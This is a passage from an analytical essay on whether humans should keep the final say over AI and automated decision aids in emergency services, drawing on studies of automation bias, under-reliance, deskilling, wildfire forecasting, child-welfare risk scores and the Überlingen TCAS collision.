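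In this experiment, clinicians more often relied too little on recommendations than too much. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no support, and the summary alone made no significant difference. Clinicians who had already chosen the right answer when they saw a wrong recommendation kept their answer 29 times and abandoned it twice. In 103 of 306 decisions, the clinician had answered and moved on before the correct recommendation appeared. When it did appear in time, clinicians corrected an earlier mistake 15 times and left one uncorrected 51 times.

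The recommendations may not account for all of the improvement. In the cases with recommendations, the final answers that clinicians had chosen before any recommendation appeared were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in the cases with no support. The 64 per cent figure excludes mistakes that clinicians later corrected, which could explain part of the gap, but 15 corrections are probably too few to explain all of it.

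Pathologists relied more on AI under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but its wrong advice also led experts to abandon assessments they had previously got right, at a rate of about 7 per cent. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

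The timing of the advice may explain why the clinicians and the pathologists behaved so differently. Most of the clinicians had already decided when a recommendation appeared, whereas the pathologists could see the AI's estimate while they looked at the image. A dispatcher who sees a priority score before she finishes questioning the caller is closer to the pathologists' position.

Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced experts depended less on the AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on finding collapsed lungs in chest images, cites one study in which the most junior readers gained most from AI and another in which inexperienced readers were the most susceptible to its errors. New dispatchers, who most need the software, may therefore also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

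### Under-reliance and repeated false alarms

Some professionals rarely follow AI advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment with dermatologists. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10 per cent). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86 per cent).

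The dermatologists' final answers were right in 626 of these 1,953 cases. They would have been right in 569 if they had ignored the AI completely and in 1,384 if they had always followed it. People usually want an overseer to resist bad advice, and the dermatologists did, but they also resisted good advice and lost many more right answers that way than they kept by resisting bad advice.

False alarms are a likely cause of under-reliance in emergency work. If most alerts turn out to be dust or fog, analysts learn to expect that and may open alerts later or not at all. Some of this is reasonable, since alerts that are rarely true deserve less effort. It becomes under-reliance when people ignore alerts that were still worth a quick look.

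This can make a more sensitive detector less useful. Suppose analysts cannot tell real alerts from false ones until they open them. The share of plumes that they find through alerts is then at most

detector's sensitivity × share of alerts that analysts open

In a hypothetical example, a detector set to a low threshold catches 90 per cent of plumes but raises so many false alarms that analysts open only 80 per cent of its alerts, so they find at most 72 per cent of the plumes. At a higher threshold, the detector catches 85 per cent and analysts open 95 per cent of the alerts, so they find at most 81 per cent. Setting the threshold for the most cautious user can therefore reduce the number of plumes found unless there are extra staff to check the alerts.

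There is little evidence on the size of this effect in dispatch. Participants in the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* thought that excessive or incorrect suggestions might distract physicians and cause delays, but the survey did not measure behaviour. The Copenhagen trial did not vary the false-alarm rate, so it cannot show whether false alarms led dispatchers to ignore alerts. A dispatch centre could learn more by checking its own logs for whether staff respond more slowly to an alert after a run of false ones than after a real one.

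### Tests of the remedies

A system can display its confidence to help people decide when to check its output. Raees and Papangelis list one experiment that tried this, and it had no effect on appropriate reliance. The Swedish trial displayed the software's confidence and its ranking together, so its result does not show the effect of either one alone. Stated confidence can help only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. A detector that gives a bank of fog a score of 95 per cent will mislead any analyst who trusts the number. People may also not know how to act on the information. One physician told the trauma researchers that a "medium risk" label would not make clear whether the system was recommending treatment.

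Explanations have had mixed effects on how appropriately people rely on AI estimates. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations that cited similar examples or listed the most influential data did not make reliance more appropriate, and several studies linked explanations to over-reliance. One experiment with deductive explanations had a better result.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) recorded what doctors looked at when an AI's advice was dangerous. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing a nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A screen then displayed doses from a fictitious AI, with four kinds of explanation. A third of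 the recommendations were unsafe, meaning they were severe overdoses or underdoses. The doctors had no time limit.

If the AI had been about to give the doses automatically, the doctors would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones, which includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised bad doses from what they already knew, which suggests that the explanations contributed little.

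Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's estimate has better support. Raees and Papangelis found positive results for methods that force people to think before accepting advice, though 20 of the 22 studies in their review used people without relevant expertise. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which found steep drops in face-matching performance when the AI was wrong, calls the evidence for this approach preliminary. In the trauma experiment, clinicians who had already chosen the right answer rarely gave it up when a wrong recommendation appeared, whereas six of the 12 decisions that were still open went wrong. This is consistent with the approach, but the open decisions may have been harder.

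This remedy can also make people stubborn. The dermatologists who rejected so much good advice had answered first, as had the clinicians who left 51 mistakes uncorrected. It also takes time. FireRescue1's *AI is an assistant, not an automator* (2026) reports a talk in which the technology executive Dan Chuparkoff advised fire officers to do their own work first and then have AI assess it. That suits a training plan, but a dispatcher with a caller on the line has little time for it. She could record her first judgement with a single key, and the software could alert her only when its estimate differed.

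Training on the errors people make with automation reduced commission errors, meaning following the aid's wrong instructions, in Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students. All of them learned that the aid could be wrong. One group was told that they could check its instructions, a second was told that they must, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better, and it still followed 43% of them. The training had no effect on omission errors.

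Skitka tried two other safeguards in that experiment, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction and adding a second crew member. Neither made a difference. The second person also had to solve arithmetic problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. A colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more, but few control rooms have one.

General training in AI does not make people immune to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared AI-trained physicians who received some wrong advice with others who received only correct advice. The wrong advice misled the first group, according to Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* Both groups had the training, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

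More specific training might work better. Dispatchers could listen to recordings of calls that their own software had misjudged, such as cardiac arrests in which the caller reported normal breathing. None of these experiments tested that. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that training and new procedures do not address every cause of omission errors, and that apparent over-reliance may have several causes.

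Defenders of human authority often say that people take more care over decisions they must answer for. Mosier and colleagues tested this on airline pilots. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, a rule that names a dispatcher as responsible will not make her conscientious.

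### Loss of skill

Practice without the system is meant to preserve the skills people need when it fails. The best measured sign that these skills can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous. Sánchez describes a study in which this share fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in examinations without AI after doctors began using AI routinely.

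The study compared the periods before and after, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further research. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the wider literature, found that studies rarely mentioned loss of skill and had not systematically tested for it over time.

Colonoscopy also shows why a service might accept some loss. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If a clinic gained those 14 points whenever the AI worked and lost 6 points whenever it did not, it would still detect more overall unless the AI was unavailable for about 70 per cent of examinations. This is only a rough guide, because it combines figures from two studies and assumes that failures are spread evenly. In emergency work they may not be, because a large wildfire can cut the power and network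 links that cameras depend on just when the region most needs people who can manage without them.

The colonoscopy finding applies best to analysts who look for smoke, since they also search images for something faint and easily missed. It may apply to call-takers who listen for signs of cardiac arrest, though they keep some of their practice because they still question callers when software is running. For incident commanders, it is little more than a warning. They learn from a small number of serious fires, and the finding doesn't show whether forecasts would weaken that learning or improve it by letting commanders compare their own expectations with a model's.

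Dispatchers may have to judge calls unaided even on ordinary days, as they did for the quarter of Copenhagen's calls that the software never analysed. A service could keep its staff in practice, and measure how well they do alone, by hiding the score at random in one case out of 20. If the score leads to one more correct choice in every 17 ambulance shortages, as the Swedish trial estimated, hiding it this often would mean about one fewer correct choice in every 340 shortages. Practising on recorded calls would avoid this loss, but staff may listen differently when no patient is waiting. None of these studies tested either method in a trial.

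### A final say as a safeguard

Giving people the final say is a safeguard only if they catch the system's errors without adding too many of their own. Gaube and colleagues describe this as the most demanding standard of oversight, harder to meet than taking over when a system fails or spotting its wrong outputs.

Suppose an AI recommends 10,000 doses and 100 are unsafe. Doctors who behaved as they did in the simulated intensive-care experiment would stop 83 of the unsafe doses and 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones, or about 35 safe doses for each unsafe one. Their veto is worth having if giving an unsafe dose is more than about 35 times as bad as stopping a safe one. In intensive care it probably is, because a doctor who rejects a safe dose will usually prescribe another reasonable one. The same ratio would be hard to defend in an ambulance queue, where each needless override may leave a sicker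 patient waiting.

Doctors would probably stop fewer safe doses if only one dose in a hundred were unsafe. They might also stop a smaller share of the unsafe ones, because people have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. The students whose aid was right 94 per cent of the time followed most of its wrong instructions. A veto may therefore become a weaker safeguard as the system improves, although there will also be fewer errors to catch.

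To guard against dangers that the software misses, a service needs either someone who looks without waiting for an alert or another source of information. Wildfire agencies also get phone calls from the public. Medical dispatchers can learn from the caller, as long as they ask their own questions and don't treat the lack of an alert as evidence that the patient's heart is beating.

Before an agency relies on a human veto, it should test its dispatchers in training sessions, using past cases with known outcomes and some deliberately wrong recommendations. If they accept most of the wrong recommendations, the agency needs a different safeguard for those cases, even if a dispatcher approves every call.

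## Unpredictable events and knowledge the model lacks

Tests on past cases can show whether dispatchers catch familiar errors. They reveal much less about an emergency unlike any in the records, and defenders of human authority often have that kind of emergency in mind. Their argument has four premises:

1. Models learn from past cases.
2. Emergencies often differ from past cases in ways that matter.
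3. People at the scene notice those differences.
4. They use what they notice well.

If all four are true, people at the scene should be able to overrule the model in unpredictable emergencies, even if the model is more accurate on ordinary days. By the formula for joint accuracy, they only have to be right more often than the model when they overrule it.

### Learning from past fires

Howard (2025), in *Wildfire Management*, told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US federal auditor, that modellers find patterns in historical data and apply them to new data. This describes smoke detectors and dispatch scores well, but conventional fire-spread models less well. The widely used Rothermel model estimates a fire's speed from the heat the fire produces and the heat needed to ignite the fuel beside it. Such a model can give a reasonable forecast for a mix of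 wind, slope and dry fuel that nobody has recorded, if its equations still hold. Howard reports that researchers have mostly used machine learning to improve the inputs to wildfire models, such as maps of vegetation. The first premise is therefore true of most AI systems, but not of every forecast that a commander receives.

The second premise concerns distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people use it on. Sometimes the inputs change, as when a smoke detector trained on summer images has to work against snow. Sometimes a danger becomes more common. If a heatwave doubles the share of emergency calls that involve cardiac arrest, a model that doesn't account for the weather will give probabilities that are too low. The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change, which is harder to spot. If beetles have killed half the trees in a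 forest since surveyors last mapped it, a moderate wind may drive a fire much faster than it used to, even though the software's inputs look normal. David Calkin, a US Forest Service researcher, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2021 that modellers have only historical data to work with, and that climate change is making the future harder to model.

Records contain few extreme fires, and Howard warned that this may limit AI's usefulness for forecasting them, though she did not measure how much worse the forecasts are. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence in Natural Hazard Modeling* (2023) adds that some rural areas may have too little data to train models.

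A model's training data can miss rare events entirely. Suppose the data include 3,000 fires, none of which jumped a wide river. If 1 fire in 1,000 did so, the chance of finding none among 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the records cannot confidently rule out that rate. It would mean seven or eight such fires among the 7,553 in Cal Fire's jurisdiction in 2024. A good average score can also hide poor performance on these fires. At that rate, a model that was right about 90 per cent of ordinary fires and 30 per cent of the river-jumping ones would have an overall accuracy of 89.94 per cent. Boussioux and colleagues left the days of fastest growth out of their data, so their model's score on later fires does not show a commander how well it performs on such days.

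Developers can fill some of the gap with simulated fires. Rick Stratton, a Forest Service fire analyst, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that firefighters see a limited amount in their short careers, while analysts can now model thousands of artificial seasons. But a simulation can produce only the behaviour that its equations allow, so if they leave out the winds that a very large fire creates, every artificial season will lack those winds too.

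### Facts missing from the model

Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service mentioned residents without cars, an example that supports the third premise. He told Axios that a model "only knows what we can provide to it." He also said that a machine does not have 30 years of experience fighting fires.

People can know a decisive fact that is missing from the software's data, but the commander may not be one of them. She may have arrived from another state that morning, and the person who knows about the residents may be a neighbour. Before the season began, the agency could also have recorded which households have no car. The commander might then learn this from the software.

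Sensors can also give a model information that the human decision-maker lacks. Krasuski describes a project that gathers temperature and carbon monoxide readings from inside a burning building, tracks firefighters' positions and monitors their heart activity, none of which a commander in the street can see.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of a missing fact in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would set the formula aside, however good its record, because it does not account for broken legs. Meehl nevertheless thought that clinicians should depart from a formula only rarely, and Krasuski traces the sceptical view of expert judgement back to Meehl's 1954 monograph on clinical and statistical prediction.

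The broken leg is persuasive because it is certain and because it almost rules out a trip to the cinema. Most observations at a fire are weaker. How strong they need to be depends on the estimate and on the decision threshold. Suppose software puts the chance that a fire will reach a village at 1 per cent, and the agency evacuates at 10 per cent. Expressed as odds, the estimate is 1 to 99 and the threshold is 1 to 9. By Bayes' theorem,

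odds after an observation = odds before it × (how often people see it when the fire reaches the village ÷ how often they see it when the fire does not)

To justify evacuating, the commander therefore needs to see something at least 11 times as common in fires that reach the village as in similar fires that don't. A sudden wind change that the forecast missed might well meet this standard, but a bad feeling probably would not. If the software has already received the new wind reading, she has to avoid counting it twice.

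### How experienced commanders decide

The best-known research on the fourth premise comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about an unusual and demanding incident. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then arranged the events on a timeline and, for each point where the officer could have acted differently, asked which options the officer had seen and why they chose the one they did.

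The interviews covered 156 such points. Fewer than 12 per cent showed any sign that the officer had compared two or more options. At more than 80 per cent, officers recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the usual action for it. Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision-making. The finding is more convincing because they first pressed officers for comparisons and calculations, and looked for another description only when officers could not supply these.

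Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, describes three levels of the process. At the simplest, the commander matches the situation to a familiar type and knows at once what to do. One officer insisted that he had made no decision when he took his hoses inside a burning house. Attacking from outside would have pushed the fire deeper into the building, so he saw no alternative. At the second level, something unexpected happens, and the commander looks for a new explanation that fits. At the third, she imagines carrying out an action, changes it if she foresees a problem, and drops it if the changes don't help. She takes the first action that seems workable rather than searching for the best one.

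Klein and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which training in analytic methods improved people's decisions when they had enough time, but not when time was short. This is a good reason for a commander not to compare options formally at a house fire, but a weaker reason to ignore a forecast, because software can make the comparison in seconds.

Klein and colleagues aimed to describe how commanders decide, so their interviews cannot establish that the commanders decided well. The commanders described incidents from memory, usually from the past year. The researchers also had to infer many of the alternatives, because the commanders rarely thought of themselves as choosing between options.

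In his 1995 talk, Klein also examined 25 decisions that he and his colleagues had labelled poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common reason, and fewer resulted from a lack of timely information. In other cases the decision-maker had all the necessary information but explained away each clue that did not fit. This complicates the argument from unpredictability, because a commander can notice that a fire is behaving strangely and still persuade herself that it is ordinary.

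### When intuition deserves trust

In 2009 Klein wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuitive judgement. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues an expert can see reliably indicate what will happen next. The expert also needs enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

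House fires meet these conditions fairly well, because heat and smoke obey physical laws and a commander who sends a crew through the front door usually learns within minutes whether it was a good idea. Evacuations meet them badly, because most commanders order few of them, and when a fire turns away from an evacuated village, the commander learns very little about whether the risk was 2 per cent or 20.

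Krasuski doubts that commanders get enough practice to develop skilled intuition, which on his reading of Kahneman and Klein takes tens of thousands of hours with high-quality feedback. Warsaw's most experienced commander had spent 1,256 hours in command, or about 31 forty-hour weeks, with middling feedback. The comparison is a little unfair because commanders also learn from drills and from fires where someone else is in charge. But the 1,256 hours cover every kind of fire, and Krasuski warns that someone may be skilled with one kind and not another.

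The 2009 paper also gives reason to doubt that people judge unpredictable emergencies better than models do. Emergencies can be unpredictable because the outcome depends on many weak cues and a good deal of luck, as with the number of fires on a dry day. According to Krasuski, Kahneman and Klein suggest that algorithms do significantly better than people in such conditions, probably because a formula applies weak cues consistently and people do not. Emergencies can also be unpredictable because something new is happening. The model then has no relevant data, and the commander has no relevant experience. She recognises situations by their likeness to past ones, so a truly novel fire weakens her judgement as well as the model's estimate.

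The commander still has some advantages over a model. If she realises that she does not recognise the situation, she can send a scout, phone someone who knows the valley, or pull her crew back until she understands more. She can also reason about causes, as Klein's commanders did when they imagined carrying out a plan. Many models produce a number for an unfamiliar input just as they do for a familiar one, although developers can add a check that flags inputs unlike the training data. A novel event is therefore a good reason to let the commander slow down or withdraw, but not to trust her prediction of where the fire will go. Human judgement has its clearest advantage when an event is new to the model but easy for a person to understand, such as a broken leg.

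### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A technical fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see whether people notice when a real system is wrong. Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records such as past contact with welfare services. If the software put any child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low.

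*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those that correct data would have produced. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. The extra attention seems to have been justified, since after investigating, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

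Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They sent 66 per cent of all reports marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake, for investigation. In a later analysis of the same fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) concluded that workers appropriately overrode the tool in most cases but showed slight automation bias where rejecting a report required a supervisor's approval. The need for approval may have discouraged them, just as having to write justifications could discourage a dispatcher.

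A score was "wrong" here if it differed from what the software would have calculated with correct data. The workers could still see the correct records in another system, and they had learned to judge reports before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The episode is good evidence that people can correct a faulty estimate when they have an independent source of information, such as a second camera that an analyst can check. It doesn't show how they would cope with something unprecedented, because the workers were dealing with familiar kinds of reports.

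Fogliato and colleagues describe less reassuring results from Maryland, where Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which people had miscalculated the sentencing recommendation. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they gave more lenient sentences when the recommendation was too low.

People may also override a score for reasons other than better knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Albright (2019) in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced substantially larger racial and socioeconomic disparities than the workers did.

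The harm a faulty score does also depends on whether anyone pays attention to it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If hotline workers do the same, a wrong score of 20 is likely to matter much more than a wrong score of 12.

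### A firebreak with a 10 per cent chance

In the summer of 2020, firefighters in northern California built a firebreak on a ridge a few miles from a town, and a wildfire from the Klamath National Forest overran it. Will Harling, who was captaining a fire engine, then received an email from Chris Dunn, a forestry researcher at Oregon State University whose statistical analysis had given the ridge a 10 per cent chance of stopping the fire. Harling told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that crews had spent a great deal on a "useless break" that, according to the analysis, "had no chance".

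Harling got the email after the fire had crossed the break, and nothing in his account suggests that the crews had seen the analysis when they chose the ridge. They therefore did not overrule it, and the case does not show that the model did better than human judgement.

The failure is also only weak evidence that the 10 per cent figure was correct. Suppose the commander had given the break a 50 per cent chance of holding. It would fail 90 per cent of the time if the model was right and 50 per cent of the time if she was, so a single failure multiplies the odds favouring the model's figure over hers by only 1.8. People are also more likely to retell a story like this than one in which the break held despite a low estimate.

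Even if the 10 per cent estimate was correct, building the break may have been sensible. A 10 per cent chance of saving a town could justify several days of hard work, unless the work put the crew in serious danger or a break on another ridge had a 40 per cent chance. To test the model, researchers would need to follow many breaks and check whether about a tenth of those given a 10 per cent estimate held. They would still learn little about the ridges that commanders rejected, because crews would not have built breaks there.

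Howard gives an example in which responders did use a model. During a 2022 wildfire in Colorado, a Forest Service machine-learning tool called Potential Control Locations indicated that they had a better chance of controlling the fire on its western side. They planned their response and deployed crews accordingly. Nobody knows what they would have done without the tool, so this case, like Harling's, proves little.

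### How fire managers use decision tools

*Wildfire decision support tools* (Rapp, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how managers use these tools, nearly all from the United States and based mainly on interviews. The tools include fire models, maps of good places to stop a fire and structured planning processes, so not all of them involve AI.

Managers used the tools to set objectives and weigh trade-offs, but also to confirm what they already thought and to document their decisions. Noble and Paveglio (2020), one of the reviewed studies, found that managers used the federal decision support system most often to justify and document decisions they had already made, because its results arrived too late to help. In another reviewed study, managers reported that risk maps had not changed their actions but had helped confirm them or show where to check conditions on the ground.

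Confirmation from the map is useful if the manager would have changed her plan if the map had contradicted it. If she consulted the map only to add it to the file, it contributed nothing to the decision. Interviews cannot easily distinguish these cases, because in both the manager will recall that the map supported her plan.

Some managers distrusted models because the results did not match conditions on the ground, as the third premise would lead one to expect. Others believed that a good fire manager does not need such tools, and some felt pressure to put every fire out quickly, with little room to consider anything else. Neither of these reasons depends on knowing something about the fire that the model lacks. Rapp and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to whether the tools improve decisions, so it is unclear from these studies whether managers are right to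 set them aside.

Bringing local knowledge into the discussion before anyone has to overrule a model may work better. Buettner, Aldworth and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation to support wildfire risk-based decision-making*, studied a Forest Service process in which administrators and incident teams discuss strategy together, using maps and model results. They observed the process at three groups of fires in 2023 and interviewed 30 people.

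At the Mosca Fire in Colorado, administrators wanted to use favourable weather to put the fire out directly by sending in a specialist crew. The crew's leaders explained their tactics and how they would limit the danger, and said they were confident of success. After some debate, the administrators sent them in, and the fire burned only 8 acres (3 hectares). The good weather may have mattered more than the meeting, and a confident crew can be wrong. Still, the leaders knew things about their crew that a map of the terrain does not show. Buettner and colleagues add that methods exist for calculating the chance that a fire line will hold, but that teams do not use them during incidents. So nobody at the Mosca Fire had to choose between a crew's judgement and a calculated probability, as was also the case on Harling's ridge.

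### What people can tell the software in time

People can put much of their local knowledge into a model before an emergency. Chris Chambers, a fire chief in Ashland, Oregon, spent months mapping the grass and dry brush around his city and entered the data into Dunn's models. The results helped him decide where to burn off vegetation and build defences. When people can supply a fact in advance, the argument from unpredictability is a stronger reason to collect better data than to give people the final say.

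Commanders learn other things too late to enter them into the model. Klein reports that the commanders in his first study made about 80 per cent of their decisions in less than a minute. A commander who sees a roof begin to sag has no time to enter this on a tablet and wait for a new forecast before ordering her crew out. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. The officer who took his hoses into the burning house did not think he had made a decision, so he would have struggled to type in his reasons for it.

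In such cases, the person who sees the danger needs the authority to act without waiting for the model, but only on matters she knows about, such as the safety of her own crew. The Swedish trial likewise let dispatchers decide who went first in an ambulance shortage when the choice depended on a local fact.

An agency that records overrides can also use them to test the fourth premise, by asking staff what they noticed that the model lacked. It should ask before the outcome is known, because people easily find good reasons afterwards. Some will name a fact that others can check, such as a locked gate or a change of wind, and some will say only that the fire felt wrong. If overrides based on a checkable fact usually prove right and the others do no better than the model, the agency can train commanders to look for such a fact, when they have time, before they overrule an estimate. If the hunches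 usually prove right too, the agency has good evidence that its commanders have the kind of skill Klein described.

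## Decisions too fast for human review

The case against giving humans the final say is strongest when a sensor detects a danger before anyone at the scene does and there is no time to consult a person. If the harm occurs before a reviewer can respond, requiring approval makes the outcome worse, even if the reviewer would have made the right decision.

### The cost of waiting

Review is worth having when

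(machine's error rate − error rate after review) × loss from an error > expected cost of waiting

Suppose human review cuts the error rate from 10 to 6 per cent, each error causes 100 units of harm, and each minute of delay causes 1 unit. Review then prevents an average of (0.10 − 0.06) × 100 = 4 units of harm per case, so it reduces total harm only if it takes less than four minutes. The limit is short because review delays every case but prevents only four errors per hundred cases. The four minutes start when the machine could have acted, so they include the time before anyone notices the alert.

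A faster review may not help. If a one-minute check cut the error rate only to 9.5 per cent, it would prevent half a unit of loss but add a whole unit through delay. No review is worthwhile when a quick check catches few errors and a careful one takes too long.

Waiting often does almost no harm until a deadline, after which the harm rises sharply. If a warning comes 30 seconds before a room ignites and the crew needs 20 seconds to get out, a reviewer can safely take five seconds to check it, but taking fifteen may kill them. The time available for review is the warning time minus the time the action takes, which is 10 seconds in this case.

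Sometimes the check can happen after the action has begun. A dispatcher can send an ambulance, keep questioning the caller and recall the crew two minutes later. The patient loses no time, and a mistake usually results in only a short wasted trip. The argument for removing people from the decision is therefore strongest when there is very little time to spare and nobody can undo the harm of acting late.

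### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS (ACAS is the generic name), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first alerts the pilots to another aircraft with a traffic advisory. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre. According to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, the instruction usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

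On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
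| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

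The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instructions would probably have worked too if both crews had followed them. The accident therefore shows that two workable plans can be fatal when each crew follows a different one, not that the TCAS plan was better than the controller's.

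A rule that the controller always prevails would also have removed the conflict if both crews had obeyed it, but TCAS was the better choice for the last half-minute because the two units were exchanging data directly. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions. Another aircraft called just as the Boeing reported that it was descending, so he missed the report. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left.

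According to ICAO (2002), its training objectives, circulated in 1997, already instructed pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. The Tupolev's operations manual, however, gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. There had also been a warning 17 months before the collision, when a trainee controller in Japan gave an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. Two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet, according to the aviation writer Albright (2012).

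In August 2002 ICAO urgently asked governments to stress that pilots must follow the advisory. The current British rule, CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow it immediately, even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

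The exception is narrow. Warnings of a stall, sudden wind changes or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS, but seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason to disobey an advisory. ICAO cautions that the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, particularly at night. Disobeying also puts others at risk. CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that ignoring an advisory limits what the other aircraft's system can do, making it less effective than if the first aircraft had carried no system.

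Pilots still often fail to comply with collision-avoidance advisories from TCAS. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories using a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace. After eight seconds, pilots were following 37.9 per cent of them correctly by a strict measure, and 55.0 per cent by one that allowed for reaction time and the limits of the aircraft. In another 31.4 per cent, on the second measure, pilots were manoeuvring in the right direction but too weakly. Compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 33 per cent on either measure.

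The radar data updated only every four seconds, and the study did not investigate the pilots' reasons. It still suggests that people can keep much of the authority in practice even when a rule gives a system priority. Airbus offers an autopilot and flight-director function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre correctly, which may improve compliance more than another reminder would.

Überlingen also supports the case for human authority, because it shows that a shortage of time can result from an earlier failure. Maintenance work that night had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen. The BFU found that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, giving him ample time to separate the aircraft before TCAS became involved. Before an agency lets software act because its staff have too little time, it should find out whether it could give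 them more.

### Trains and earthquake warnings

Physics limits how early an earthquake warning can come. An earthquake sends out a fast P-wave, which rarely does damage, and a slower, more destructive S-wave. Sensors near the source detect the P-wave, and a computer estimates the earthquake's location and size and sends alerts ahead of the S-wave. Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail network around San Francisco, connects its trains to ShakeAlert, the warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates. An alert automatically slows the trains to 27 mph (43 km/h), according to *October 16* (2025), BART's announcement of an earthquake drill.

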